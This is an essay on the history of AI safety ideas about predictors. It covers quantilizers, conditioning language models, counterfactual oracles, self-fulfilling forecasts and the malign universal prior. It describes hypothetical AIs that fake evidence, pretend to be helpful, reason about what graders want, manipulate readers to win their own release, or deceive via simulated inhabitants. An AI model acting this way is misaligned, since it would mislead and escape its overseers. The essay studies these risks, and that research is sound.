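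### Taylor's quantilizer

MIRI announced Taylor's paper on the quantilizer in 2015 and illustrated the danger of maximising using the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If the system's goal includes only profit, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a "base distribution", a set of probabilities for actions that people consider fairly safe. Taylor suggested learning this distribution from what humans do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best ones up to a total probability *q*, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It behaves like the people it learned from when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches a maximiser that always takes the best action people might take.

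Because the remaining probabilities add up to *q*, the quantilizer has to divide each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *γ*(*a*) is the original probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is its new probability and *c*(*a*) is its cost, which can't be negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*γ*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

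So the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the original behaviour. If human traders would cause a crash on one day in a million, a quantilizer that uses the best 1% of their actions would cause one on at most one day in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody has described a crash to the system. But if *q* is one in a million, the bound allows a crash every day, so it guarantees nothing.

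Conditioning a predictor has the same mathematical form. The model keeps the possible worlds that contain the evidence and discards the rest. The remaining worlds have a total probability of *m* + *h*(1 − *m*), so the model divides by that amount, as the quantilizer divides by *q*. By Taylor's bound, the probability of a hostile AI is at most *m* / (*m* + *h*(1 − *m*)), the same expression as before. An AI that always fakes the evidence reaches this bound exactly, because none of the discarded worlds contain it.

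The designer of a quantilizer has more control than someone who prompts a language model. The designer chooses *q* and tries to choose a safe base distribution. The person writing the prompt doesn't know how low a probability the model assigns to it, and the base distribution includes everything to which the model assigns any probability, including hostile AIs.

*RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) had already described GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose *q* is the chance that a human would write the prompt. Since that chance is tiny, any guarantee is very weak. If each of a prompt's hundred tokens had a probability of one half, the whole prompt would have a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But a weak guarantee doesn't imply a high risk. A prompt for a soup recipe may be just as improbable, and a hostile AI is no more likely than a cook to have written it. The risk rises only when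 the evidence fits a hostile AI better than it fits people.

Hubinger and colleagues clearly borrow from Taylor, whom they cite, in a later discussion of decision transformers, which predict how much reward an output will earn before producing it. They write that asking such a model for a moderately good result, instead of the best possible one, effectively treats it as a quantilizer. They don't mention quantilizers in their argument about hostile AIs. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule to an unlikely request would arrive at the same formula, so the resemblance is weak evidence that this argument came from Taylor too.

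### Does fine-tuning only select a conditional?

The remedies assume that the model is still a predictor when people use it. Most people use models that companies have trained further, so the plan also has to account for what that training does. Hubinger and colleagues defined the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictive model with a particular condition built in. They considered the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

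They described two ways it could be false. A pretrained model needs some machinery for planning to predict people who plan, and further training might keep that machinery but discard the rest of the predicted person, leaving an agent that plans for itself. Alternatively, the condition might be so complicated that training more easily finds a simple agent that works out what earns a high reward.

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have selected. Rewarding helpful answers could select either a helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful. If the hypothesis is false, a carefully written prompt gives no assurance, because an agent could keep pursuing its own goal whatever the prompt describes.

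By 2026, the premise had some support, but Marks and colleagues, who call it the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, judged its strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence. In its favour, they cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that the same patterns of internal activity for traits such as flattery were involved whether a prompt or further training had changed the model's character. Assistants also still behave much like pretrained models outside the usual chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the sentence as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file.

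Other results are harder to explain as conditioning. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document about making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text was not a conversation with an assistant. A pure predictor would normally continue the document. Conditioning can also only select abilities that a model already has, but in work by Donoway and colleagues (2025), small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles during fine-tuning. But Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that later training often adds little to a model's abilities.

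Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty. OpenAI reports that several of its frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted. This is consistent with the premise, since a predictor could portray a student who writes to please an examiner. But if training has selected that kind of character, a prompt that asks for an honest researcher's work may produce whatever the character thinks a grader would accept.

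### How text about AI changes a model

The main concern in the 2023 paper was training data written by AIs. Later experiments found that text about AIs can also change how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of this.

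Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it added type hints, a kind of label in computer code, only when it was being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data. Including more descriptions of AIs behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, while including more descriptions of good behavior improved it.

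Anthropic calls this kind of effect out-of-context reasoning, because the model acts on facts that the prompt doesn't mention. The effect makes removing AI-written text look like an incomplete remedy, since a filter could remove every sentence written by an AI and still leave thousands of human stories about hostile AIs. Checking each document for harmful content may not be enough either. In a summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi reports that models can combine individually harmless details and infer a much broader character from them.

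These findings matter more because companies have not followed the advice to predict only humans. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training a model to act as an AI was probably a bad idea. But they recognised that a model predicting a human would also claim to be human, which is a serious fault in an assistant. They suggested having a second model rewrite the answers as if they came from an AI.

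Companies instead train assistants to present themselves as AIs, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. This resembles the 2023 remedy of conditioning on a world where AIs are safe, except that developers put the condition in the data instead of the prompt. The 2023 paper also suggested that developers could change the data by filtering out text that made a desired condition seem implausible, but it warned that the model might then learn to predict the filter.

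## Did the remedy for self-fulfilling predictions come from the counterfactual oracle?

Even a predictor that never imitates a hostile AI can do harm, because people act on its forecasts and may make them come true. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking the model what would happen if people had ignored its output because of a random number. They described this as closely related to the counterfactual oracle and cited a 2017 paper on it that Armstrong co-wrote. So the remedy came partly from the counterfactual oracle, but several people had proposed similar devices before 2017, and the 2023 version works differently from the one in the paper.

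### Two forecasts that would both come true

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if nobody forecasts trouble. A widely trusted AI publishes a forecast. If it puts the risk above 20%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank's chance of failing rises to 99%. The table gives the average log loss for three possible forecasts (lower is better).

| Forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Loss if people read the forecast | Loss if nobody reads it |
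|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 99% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 4.38 |

When people read the forecast, a forecast of a 5% chance of failure would be accurate, and so would one of 99%. The expected log loss is lower at 99%, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. A system that compared forecasts by their expected scores would therefore choose 99% and cause the run. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but such rules guarantee honest forecasts only when the forecast can't change the outcome.

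A forecast that is still accurate after people have read it is called a fixed point. The problem is much older than AI safety. Heitzig recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026) that social scientists were debating by 1928 whether public predictions of social events could be correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem about continuous functions to show that a correct public prediction can exist. The bank example has two correct predictions, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

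### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would give it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer. Their counterfactual oracle follows a different procedure:

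1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later.
2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, that this will be an erasure event.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

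Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score in that case. The answer doesn't affect the probability of an erasure, so the oracle does best by giving the answer with the highest expected score when nobody reads it. An unread answer can't change *F*, so the scoring rule works as intended, and the best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. The oracle gets no reward for manipulating readers, because they see the answer only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

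In the last column of the bank table, the oracle answers 5%, and a forecast of 99% would score very badly. If erasures happen once in a thousand questions, every expected loss shrinks by the same factor, so the forecasts keep the same ranking. But learning is slow, because getting ten thousand scored answers would take about ten million questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but profits came out 30% higher than its published forecasts, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. This makes no difference for the bank,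 since a forecast of 5% also comes true when people read it.

The design also restricts what people can ask and do. A question about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users who lose an answer must also not ask a second oracle the same question. If they would, the first oracle's forecast has to allow for people reading the second one's answer, and a prediction can again influence the outcome. A reader asked why the oracle could not assume that all later answers would go unread too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world with a very frustrated user. If each erasure has a probability of one in 1,000, three in a row have a probability of one in a billion.

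### Who first thought of erasing the answer?

Armstrong had described the design more than a year earlier. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) introduced a draft paper that called it the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and claimed it would remain safe even if its implementation was slightly imperfect.

The idea also appears in shorter forum posts from the mid-2010s. Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher at MIRI, posed a puzzle about a system that forecasts ten tennis matches. The player normally has a 75% chance of winning each match, but loses every match from the third onwards after seeing a forecast of ten losses. Forecasting ten wins gets 7.5 matches right on average, while forecasting ten losses gets 8.5 right. Fallenstein wanted the system to choose its forecast as if it were on the Moon and could only watch. Armstrong suggested something simpler, a random "scrubber" with a tiny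 chance of erasing the forecast. The system would maximise its accuracy assuming the forecast had been erased. Armstrong later recommended this as a standard precaution for oracles.

An even earlier version appears in the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. Someone there mentioned a countermeasure that others had already proposed, which was to ask the oracle for its best prediction in the case where a random event causes people to discard it. The same commenter noticed that the oracle would predict that people would ask again, a problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against repeated questions addresses. Another commenter proposed that the oracle should forecast what would happen if it handed over a blank page, and add a warning if people's reaction was likely to change the result a lot. So Armstrong developed the device and gave it a mathematical form,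 but probably did not invent it.

Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* applies a related idea to supervision. It concerns systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery and need human guidance more often than people can give it. Before each decision, the system tosses a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. If it comes up heads, a person considers the decision and gives feedback, possibly much later. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. A million decisions would require about ten consultations, so each person could supervise many machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine made in a second.

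Both designs get training data from a rare random event and have the system behave as if that event were about to happen. Armstrong's event keeps people from seeing the answer, while Christiano's brings in a person to supervise. Armstrong wanted to remove the reward for influencing people, and Christiano wanted supervision that required little human effort. Christiano was writing about counterfactual oversight by September 2015, ten months before Armstrong's draft, and *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on it. The different purposes make independent invention plausible, but the two men worked in the same small field, where people had discussed random erasure since at least 2012.

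The repeated appearances of the erasure event suggest that the problem itself leads people to it, although it looks like an arbitrary detail that would reveal borrowing. A system can learn from experience what happens when nobody reads its answers only if they sometimes go unread. If the decision to erase an answer is random and comes after the answer is given, the system can't be honest only when nobody will read it. So without the citation, the resemblance between the 2017 and 2023 proposals would be fairly weak evidence of borrowing.

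### From an oracle to a trained predictor

The 2017 oracle was still an agent that sought reward. In 2019, Christiano asked whether a system that simply predicted a sequence could replace the agent, and Armstrong concluded that it could. The predictor receives a history of observations and its own earlier predictions. Whenever an erasure happens, the history also includes a special symbol, *e*. To get a counterfactual prediction, the operators ask for the most likely next observation given the history followed by *e*.

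In the bank example, the predictor forecasts 5% when the history ends in *e*. Without *e*, it has to find a forecast that stays accurate once people read it, which could be 5% or 99%. Armstrong pointed out that operators could compare the predictions with and without *e* to estimate how much influence a forecast might have.

This brings the counterfactual oracle close to the later idea of conditioning a language model, because the erasure is now an observation that people give to a predictor. But unlike a language model trained on old text, Armstrong's predictor has a record of what happened when its earlier forecasts were erased.

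The connection with ordinary machine learning became clearer that September. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that an "erasure" just means that the current question has become a training example. On this account the method has four parts:

- The system learns by comparing its answers with correct ones, called labels.
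- Its answer can't affect the label.
- It continues to learn while people are using it.
- A random process chooses the training examples, after the system has answered.

Dai added that Christiano's counterfactual oversight was the same method applied to predicting a person. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano had explained why the training cases are chosen at random. If a system can't distinguish the cases that will become training examples from those it meets in use, then a system that behaves well in training should also behave well in use. This doesn't guarantee that a forecast will stay accurate after people have read it, as the experiment with the companies shows.

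Language-model pretraining has the first two parts. But it ends before people begin to use the model, and none of its examples are randomly sampled from the questions they later ask. Pretraining therefore gives the model no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, but it doesn't provide the assurance that the counterfactual oracle's training does about how the model will behave afterwards.

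In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable system might tamper with it. Dai replied that a good training process would produce a model that optimized for its true error rather than the recorded score. But the two kinds of model behave identically unless tampering occurs, so training scores can't be used to distinguish them. Even a model that optimized for its true error might try to change the label. Dai concluded that people needed a model that acted as if it had no influence on the label even when it did, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

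In this discussion, Hubinger distinguished two reasons why a system might sacrifice accuracy on one question to do better on later ones. The training method might reward it, for example by keeping whichever models performed best over many questions. Or the model might generalise that way even though nothing in its training rewarded it.

Hubinger had also built on the counterfactual oracle in a proposal for a contest that Armstrong ran in 2019. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automatic system would reward the oracle for coming close to the person's answer. The oracle would gradually learn to imitate a person who could consult it, much as in Christiano's HCH. Hubinger therefore knew the design well by 2019, more than three years before *Conditioning Predictive Models* appeared.

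### Can training produce self-fulfilling predictions without a plan?

In October 2019, the MIRI researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a machine that people consult on all kinds of questions. It explores whether a system that learns only to reduce its prediction errors could end up steering the world.

The bank example shows one way this could happen. Suppose developers keep retraining the forecaster on what happened after it published its forecasts. If it starts at 10%, banks of this kind fail 5% of the time, and training moves its forecast down to 5%. If it starts at 30%, they fail 99% of the time, and training moves it up to 99%. The forecasts are then accurate, so further training leaves them unchanged. The starting forecast therefore determines what happens to the banks, even though the forecaster never took the effects of its forecasts into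 account. Scoring only unread forecasts would prevent this, because training would move the forecast to 5% from either starting point.

Two days after the parable, Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a predictor whose model of the world includes a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. The model might represent this machine as an accurate forecaster without identifying it as the predictor itself. The predictor would then have no reason to choose a forecast based on the forecast's effects. That would remove deliberate manipulation, but not the problem with retraining, which doesn't require self-knowledge. Hubinger and Demski both commented on the post.

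### What Hubinger and colleagues changed

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper that training on historical text gives a model no incentive either to take its own influence into account or to ignore it. How the model answers questions about the future therefore depends on how it generalises. They were most worried that it might search for fixed points and prefer the ones that are easiest to predict, and they noted that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

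People might refuse to act on a prediction that looked catastrophic, but this would only favour futures that looked good to them. They also wouldn't always refuse. In the paper's example, the model predicts that a share price will fall. Investors as a group would prefer it to rise, but anyone who expects a fall does better by selling. Bank customers who have heard a forecast of 99% face the same incentive.

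The simplest remedy is to condition the model on nobody reading its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange, such as an AI takeover, has happened. Hubinger and colleagues preferred to have people commit in advance to ignore the output whenever a random number generator produced a particular number. The prompt would then present the model with a world in which that number had come up.

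The earlier calculation about hostile AIs shows why this helps. It again assumes an invented chance of one in a million that such an AI exists. If the AI would always make people ignore the output, and people would otherwise ignore it only once in 100,000 cases, conditioning on an ignored output raises that chance to about 9%. If a truly random number, which no AI can influence, decides whether the output is ignored, conditioning on the number leaves the chance at one in a million. But if the model treats the AI as able and certain to rig the generator, conditioning on a number that normally comes up once in 1,000 cases raises the chance to about 0.1%. Users can give the model observations that suggest the generator is random, but can't guarantee it.

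The table compares this proposal with the design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper.

| | Counterfactual oracle, 2017 | Random-number condition, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How the answer goes unread | A random process sometimes hides it | People commit to ignoring it if a certain number comes up, and the prompt supposes that it has |
| Why the system assumes this | It earns rewards only for unread answers | It conditions on the evidence in the prompt |
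| Suitable questions | Ones a machine can check later | Anything people might write about |
| Main weakness | It needs many real erasures and a secure scoring system | The model may generalise badly or suspect that someone has rigged the number |

Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the random event that keeps people from acting on the answer, but not the training procedure meant to make an oracle answer as if that event had happened. They relied on conditioning instead. In this respect, their proposal is closer to Armstrong's 2019 sequence predictor than to the paper they cite.

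Hubinger and colleagues were pessimistic about their own version too, because even if people ignore the model's output, other AIs may predict what it would have been and act on that. They concluded that the model should predict a world with no powerful AIs, a stricter condition than the one they needed to avoid hostile authors.

They also considered asking only about the past, which a prediction can't change. But the model has information about at least one later event, its own creation. It might make all its predictions consistent with having been built, and so end up predicting itself.

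### How do several predictors bring the problem back?

Two of Hubinger's co-authors, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, had studied these difficulties with Hubinger as their mentor. Their paper *Underspecification of Oracle AI* credits Armstrong with the original counterfactual oracle and introduces a broader goal, "consequence-blindness". A consequence-blind oracle ignores any connection between its prediction and the world. This is close to the property Dai had found unnatural in 2019.

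An oracle that predicts a counterfactual world is not necessarily consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle could answer a question about a world where nobody reads its forecasts, but choose the answer for its effect on people who will read it in the real world.

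Two oracles can also undo each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies each publish forecasts from a counterfactual oracle, and a high forecast from either one is enough to start the bank run. The first oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the second one's. If it predicts that the second oracle will forecast 99%, its own best forecast is also 99%, because the second forecast would cause the run even if the first were hidden. The same is true in reverse, so a pair of forecasts at 99% is stable, as is a pair at 5%.

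A single oracle can run into the same problem if it assumes that it doesn't exist. In the world it assumes, people with an important question would build another oracle, and the first would have to predict that oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes thought the only secure assumption was that oracles are impossible. Nobody knows how to train a system on that assumption, because no real question is ever settled in a world where it holds. The assumption would also make some answers less useful, since a world without AI might still produce good safety research, but not good policies for delaying AI deployment.

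Another option is to replace the oracle with a simpler one. A reply to Armstrong's scrubber post had already suggested a series of such oracles. The first predicts what will happen if people read nothing, the second predicts what will happen if they read the first one's answer, and so on. For the company that would have made a profit of 6, the first three forecasts are 6, 7.8 and 8.88, and later ones approach 10.5, where the forecast and the result agree. Stopping after a few steps accounts for some of the effect of publication without searching for a fixed point.

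The objection about several predictors was also older than the 2023 paper. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if different groups used counterfactual oracles with different random numbers, each oracle would train on outcomes that the others' published answers had influenced. In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's critique, someone had suggested that many instances of a predictor could cooperate without communicating to make one another's predictions more accurate. Two copies of a model will give the same answer to the same question even though neither affects the other. A model that treated its answer as evidence of what its copies would say might choose forecasts that made all of them more accurate. Researchers call such links "acausal", and Hubinger and colleagues gave them as another reason to exclude all powerful AIs from the predicted world.

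How this objection reached the 2023 paper is less clear than how the random event did. Hubinger took part in the discussion of Dai's post and may have read the comment about several oracles there. Acausal cooperation was a familiar idea on the forum by 2012, so the team most likely absorbed the objection indirectly, but they could also have worked it out again. Not everyone found the objection obvious. One reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, who had been thinking about counterfactual oracles for some time, admitted missing it completely.

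### Can a different scoring rule solve the problem?

If log loss rewards the wrong forecast, a natural response is to change the score. In 2022, Treutlein, Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld showed that proper scoring rules don't even guarantee a fixed point when forecasts influence outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues cite this result. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event after people read the forecast *p*. The expected log loss is

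*L*(*p*) = −*f*(*p*) ln *p* − (1 − *f*(*p*)) ln(1 − *p*)

At a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, the slope of this curve is −*f*′(*p*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The slope is zero only if *p* is one half or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event's probability. Otherwise, the system can improve its score by moving away from the accurate forecast.

Suppose the chance of a strike is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right and has an expected loss of 0.673. A forecast of 82% has a lower expected loss, 0.638, even though it raises the real chance of a strike to only 71%. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more predictable by making a strike more likely, and this reduces the loss by more than the forecast's error adds to it.

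Rubi and Johannes saw some hope that a model might learn to report its estimates instead of maximising its score, because the two policies give identical results during training and reporting is simpler. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each prove accurate once made, a system that maximised its score would choose 80%, because that leaves less uncertainty about the outcome. An honest reporter would have no preference, but it would still need some way to choose.

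In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available option. Suppose a bank has a 99% chance of surviving if a regulator rescues it and a 60% chance if the regulator waits. An expert rewarded for accuracy expects a better score if the regulator chooses the rescue, because its outcome is more predictable, so the expert may misrepresent what would happen after waiting. Hudson's solution is a zero-sum contest between several experts. In a simple version with two experts, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, the difference is zero whatever the regulator does, so neither gains when the regulator chooses the more predictable option.

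This works when forecasts affect the outcome only through the regulator's decision. It would backfire if bank customers reacted to the forecasts directly. If one expert put the chance of a run at 5%, its rival could say 99%, cause the run and win with an expected loss of 0.06, against the first expert's 2.97.

### Scientist AI and answers with more than one value

The most developed recent attempt to build a safe predictor is Scientist AI, a programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. Most of its training text would be presented as reports that a given source made a claim on a given date. The system would treat a person's stated goals as something to explain, which should make it less likely to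 adopt them as its own.

The training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the system learns from a fixed set of data and the effects of its published predictions never influence its training. This rules out the retraining that led the bank forecaster to 99%. Consequence-invariance differs from consequence-blindness because the finished system can still predict the effects of its own answers, though it has no reward for bringing about one result rather than another.

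A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be if people saw the answer than if they received none, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The program measures this increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the harm were the bank's failure, publishing 99% would raise the log-odds from −2.9 to 4.6, and a strict limit would block that answer. Publishing 5% would leave the log-odds unchanged.

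This check depends on the predictor's honesty about the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, mainly because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would push it to do so. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the sources but doesn't provide a finished method.

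Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from the "counterfactual disconnection" that James Babcock and colleagues described in 2017, and they cite the 2012 analysis of oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They contrast their approach, which aims to train a system that never develops goals, with earlier attempts to contain a superintelligence that already had them.

Heitzig reports that other papers in the programme proposed asking only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event is if nobody sees the answer. Heitzig objects that people consult an oracle intending to read its answer and be influenced by it, so a counterfactual answer describes a world they know they are not in. In Heitzig's view, the real danger is that several different answers may each be accurate if published, and a system that chooses among them could learn to choose the outcome it prefers.

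Heitzig's solution is to have the oracle report the smallest set of values that satisfies a fixed rule. The set must contain exactly the results that could follow if readers adopted any part of it as their forecast, including the result of receiving no answer. For the bank, that set is just 5%, because the risk is 5% without a forecast and stays there when people hear that figure. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value would give a range from 5% to 99%, provided that no other forecast could push the risk outside it. Customers would learn from this range that their reaction will decide the outcome, but it would give them little help in deciding what to do.

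The same approach would give a range of profits from 6 to 10.5 for the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. The counterfactual oracle's answer is 6, and the forecasts would settle at 10.5 if people kept publishing them and asking for new ones.

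## Was the worry about hostile influence on a predictor inherited or found again?

A predictor can also go wrong if it models its data as coming from a simulation whose operator is about to change what happens next. It would then predict that change, and people who trusted the prediction would act on something that would not happen in their world. Hubinger and colleagues called this "anthropic capture". Christiano had described a very similar danger in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, about an idealized mathematical predictor that no computer can run.

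### Prediction by weighing every program

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It treats every program that reproduces the observed data as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next item, the method adds up, for each possible item, the weights of the programs that output it.

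Suppose the data are 0101. A 20-bit program prints 01 over and over, while a 25-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two candidates, the next digit would be 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. The weights programs have before any data arrive are called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

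If some program generates the data without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a short program that needs a trillion years has the same weight as an equally short one that finishes in a second.

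### How could a program contain someone with a motive?

Christiano imagined people who connect a camera to such a predictor and use its forecasts for economically important decisions. One program that reproduces the recording simulates our universe and picks out what this camera sees. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to locate one camera among everything in the universe and specify how to turn its readings into bits. Christiano argued that a more roundabout program could be shorter:

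1. The program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. Over a very long time, intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
2. The inhabitants discover how simple their universe is. They realise that it has some weight in the universal prior, so events in it can affect the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
3. They work out where a program would most simply read its output from their universe, and take control of those places.
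4. They work out which data people elsewhere are likely to give to such a predictor, and reproduce those data. For a while, the program predicts the camera perfectly.
5. When an important decision depends on the forecast, they change the output to suit themselves.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restated the argument with examples, one of which puts humans in the position of the inhabitants. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control what it predicts by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so people who wanted influence would look for simpler ones.

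The table compares the lengths of two programs that reproduce the same recording. Most of the figures are invented, but the 130 bits for the other universe are close to Xu's rough estimate of 16 bytes (128 bits). That estimate covers the rules of the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off), a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output.

| What the program has to specify | Simulates our universe | Simulates another universe |
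|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 200 bits | 130 bits |
| Inhabitants who try this (a chance of about 1 in 1,000) | None | 10 bits |
| Which recording to produce | 300 bits | 340 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 480 bits |

The program with inhabitants is 20 bits shorter than the direct program, so it has about a million times the weight. This advantage depends on the inhabitants needing only 340 bits to choose the recording. They would need 500 bits, the same as the direct program, to choose it from everything in every universe. But they care only about recordings that inform important decisions, which saves them 160 bits in this example. If they saved only 130, their program would be 510 bits long and the direct program would have 1,024 times its weight.

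Xu estimated part of this saving. Perhaps one universe in a million to a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. At best, these two factors save about 40 bits, which is far too little in the example. Xu also argued that fully describing the circumstances would take at least a megabyte, compared with 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life, but acknowledged problems with this estimate. The argument therefore supports the claim that such programs exist in the prior better than the claim that they dominate it.

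The problem mattered to the early imitation proposals because they often assumed an ideal predictor of human thought. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which came out of conversations with Christiano and others, considers people who use Solomonoff induction to learn what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If the prediction came from a program with hostile inhabitants, the users would receive the inhabitants' message instead of the person's conclusions.

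### Could the inhabitants do it?

Xu argued that a program that predicts correctly for years and then misleads people doesn't have to be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The program specifies only a universe, and the inhabitants themselves decide to be accurate until they benefit from stopping.

The inhabitants would still need enormous computing power to simulate other universes, and they could use it for something they valued more. Xu thought the simulation might still be worthwhile because the computing power required is roughly fixed, while the influence could extend to many universes. People could also replace the universal prior with a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs. This might help, since evolution and the study of other universes take a long time. But Xu cited an argument by Hubinger that even very fast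 programs could be malign, because the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it, and that program need not be fast itself.

Another objection is that the inhabitants can't see what their program outputs. The output doesn't affect anything inside the simulated universe, so nothing there shows which events determine it. One critic considered a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That gives 3<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>38</sup>, possibilities, and the inhabitants have no evidence for any of them. Christiano replied that they could act on many guesses at once with few resources, and that only a tiny fraction of the guesses would have to be right. Only a tiny fraction of output rules happen to record one particular camera, too, and Christiano was confident that these were much rarer than the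 rules an entire civilisation could learn to exploit.

The inhabitants also have to identify the decisions that matter, which means predicting how people use the predictor. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) thought critics had overlooked a basic problem with the argument. The ideal predictor runs every program, including the inhabitants' own, so no program can contain a complete copy of it. The inhabitants would have to use an approximation, which would contain only rough versions of programs like theirs, and those would contain even rougher approximations, and so on. It isn't obvious that they could learn anything reliable about the real predictor this way.

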